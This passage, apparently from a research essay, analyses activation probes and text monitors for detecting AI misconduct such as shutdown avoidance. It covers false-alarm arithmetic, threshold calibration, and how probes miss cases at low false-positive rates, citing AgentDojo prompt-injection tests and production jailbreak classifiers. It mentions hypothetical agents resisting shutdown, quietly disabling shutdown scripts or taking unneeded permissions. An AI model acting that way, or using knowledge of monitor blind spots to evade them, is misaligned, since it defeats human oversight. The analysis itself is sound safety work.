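Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write extra positives modelled on the real spam. Doubling the number of positives this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Multiplying the number by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, probably because they learned the style of the synthetic emails. Probes trained on invented shutdown transcripts could likewise learn the style of those transcripts.

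These two tasks don't fully support the title's claim that probes are reliable. Spam is an easy concept for a modern language model, and Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge that success on it doesn't guarantee success on complex misalignment. When they tested the spam probes on text messages, using all the negatives lowered recall by 3.1 points. They also used no validation set, since a developer with five positives can't spare any to choose a layer or a pooling method. A frozen recipe would be most useful in that situation, because those choices would already have been made using other concepts.

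### False alarms among a million transcripts

Rare behaviour also makes false alarms a bigger problem than a good AUROC suggests. Suppose a developer uses a probe to monitor a million transcripts, 100 of which show shutdown avoidance, and the probe catches 90% of those 100.

| False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
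| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

If each alarm takes five minutes to review, the 1% threshold creates about 840 hours of work and the 0.01% threshold about 16.

A developer can't get from the first row to the second just by raising the threshold, because that also lowers recall. If both classes' scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, a probe with 90% recall at a 1% false positive rate has an AUROC of 0.995. At a 0.01% false positive rate, the same probe catches 46 of the 100 cases. Keeping 90% recall at that rate would require an AUROC of about 0.9998.

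Real scores can give much worse detection at low false-alarm rates. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) monitored an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B in AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the output of an agent's tools. A probe read the activations just after the agent had received such an instruction and predicted whether the agent would obey. The AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once in ten attempts. The sample is small, so the true detection rate could be as high as 8%. Two other monitors had false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% at thresholds meant to allow 10%.

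A probe can have a high AUROC and still have zero recall at a low false-positive rate if a few harmless transcripts get the highest scores. Suppose 6% of harmless transcripts score above every harmful one and the other 94% score below. The AUROC is 0.94, but any threshold that flags at most 5% of harmless transcripts misses every harmful one. For a shutdown-avoidance probe, those 6% could easily be ordinary conversations about shutdown.

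### Setting the threshold on harmless traffic

A developer who sets a threshold using recipes and homework questions will therefore underestimate the number of false alarms. Suppose 10,000 of the million transcripts contain ordinary talk of shutdown or power, such as an engineer restarting a server or a novelist plotting a coup. If the probe flags 5% of these and 0.01% of the rest, it raises about 600 false alarms rather than the 100 the developer expected.

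Kramár and colleagues measured a similar effect in their probes for cyberattack requests. Their selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts, but 6.7% of short harmless questions about cybersecurity and 11.5% of longer harmless conversations about it. They set the threshold using data that included ordinary requests and attacks but none of these harmless cybersecurity questions. They could accept some of these mistakes because such questions are a small part of traffic, but a company whose agents administer servers all day could not accept a shutdown probe that made equivalent mistakes on routine server work.

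The data used to set the threshold should therefore contain ordinary traffic in its natural proportions, because that traffic determines the total number of alarms. The developer also needs a separate, larger sample of harmless talk about shutdown and power, including agents that accept a shutdown and agents that request permissions they need. The developer should report the false positive rate on this sample separately.

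Low false positive rates need a lot of harmless data. Suppose the developer sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless transcripts. The true false positive rate exceeds α only if all m happened to score below the top fraction α, which has probability (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep that probability below δ, the developer needs

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

Gao calculates that, with δ at 5%, a 5% false positive rate requires 59 harmless transcripts. By the same formula, 1% requires 299 and 0.01% requires 29,956. Ten variants of one prompt don't count as ten independent transcripts. The guarantee doesn't hold if deployment traffic differs from the sample, and it doesn't cover how many harmful transcripts the probe will catch.

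The false-alarm rate must also apply to the unit people review, such as a transcript. If a monitor scores an agent after each of 50 steps and each check has an independent 0.01% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm per transcript is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A million transcripts would then produce about 5,000 false alarms, compared with 100 if the 0.01% rate applied to whole transcripts.

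### A text monitor on the same cases

A probe's value depends on what it catches that a text monitor would miss. Some previous comparisons have favoured probes and others text monitors, depending on the negative examples and the false positive rate. Gao points out that a model's activations are fully determined by its weights and the text it has processed. In principle, an ideal monitor with all of that text loses nothing by ignoring the activations. A probe's advantage must come from needing less compute, from making the information easier to extract, or from text that the other monitor can't see, such as a hidden system prompt.

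A fair comparison between a probe and a text monitor gives both the same transcripts and the same information, and sets both to the same false positive rate. It also counts how many cases both catch. Suppose the text monitor catches 70 of 100 cases and the probe catches 60. Adding the probe finds 5 more cases if both catch the same 55, and 20 more if both catch the same 40. The combined monitor also raises more false alarms, so the developer has to reset its threshold before claiming a gain.

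Checking one monitor's alarms with a second monitor can sharply reduce false alarms. In the first row of the million-transcript table, the probe raises 10,089 alarms. If a text monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate checks them, and the two monitors' errors are independent, 81 true alarms and about 100 false ones remain. A real system would remove fewer false alarms, because both monitors will flag some of the same harmless transcripts.

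### What production probes look for

Google and Anthropic both use such combinations, but the probes they describe are meant to detect misuse by people. Kramár and colleagues report that their work informed the cyberattack probes now running in user-facing versions of Gemini. They studied only probes on the model's input and left probes on its output to future work.

The paper also compares probes with text classifiers on the same test sets. The selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.71% for the smaller Flash Lite. The probe therefore had a higher error than two of the three language models, at a tiny fraction of their cost. This contradicts a statement in one place in the paper that its best probe outperforms all the language models.

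*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking jailbreaks that extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons from Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe scores the whole exchange, including the reply as Claude writes it. When the score is high enough, a text classifier also examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block it.

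In a month of live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Per million exchanges, that is 55,000 sent to the classifier and 500 flagged for refusal. How many of those 500 were real attacks is unknown. In tests on an earlier Claude model, the probe was nearly as robust as a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, and their scores were less correlated than those of two text classifiers.

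Neither paper describes a probe for misconduct by the model itself, such as deceiving its operator, resisting shutdown or taking permissions it doesn't need. Anthropic's probe is applied to Claude's replies, but its labels mark dangerous content, so it isn't meant to detect an agent quietly disabling a shutdown script. The same method of screening everything with a probe and sending suspicious cases to a text classifier could work for misconduct too. Developers would have to avoid using the probe to train the model, because a monitor may become unreliable once it is a training target, as *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) warns.

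Positive examples are harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract weapons information, and the company could pay for more. Researchers can't pay for real cases of a model resisting shutdown, because a model that resists when asked to is following instructions.
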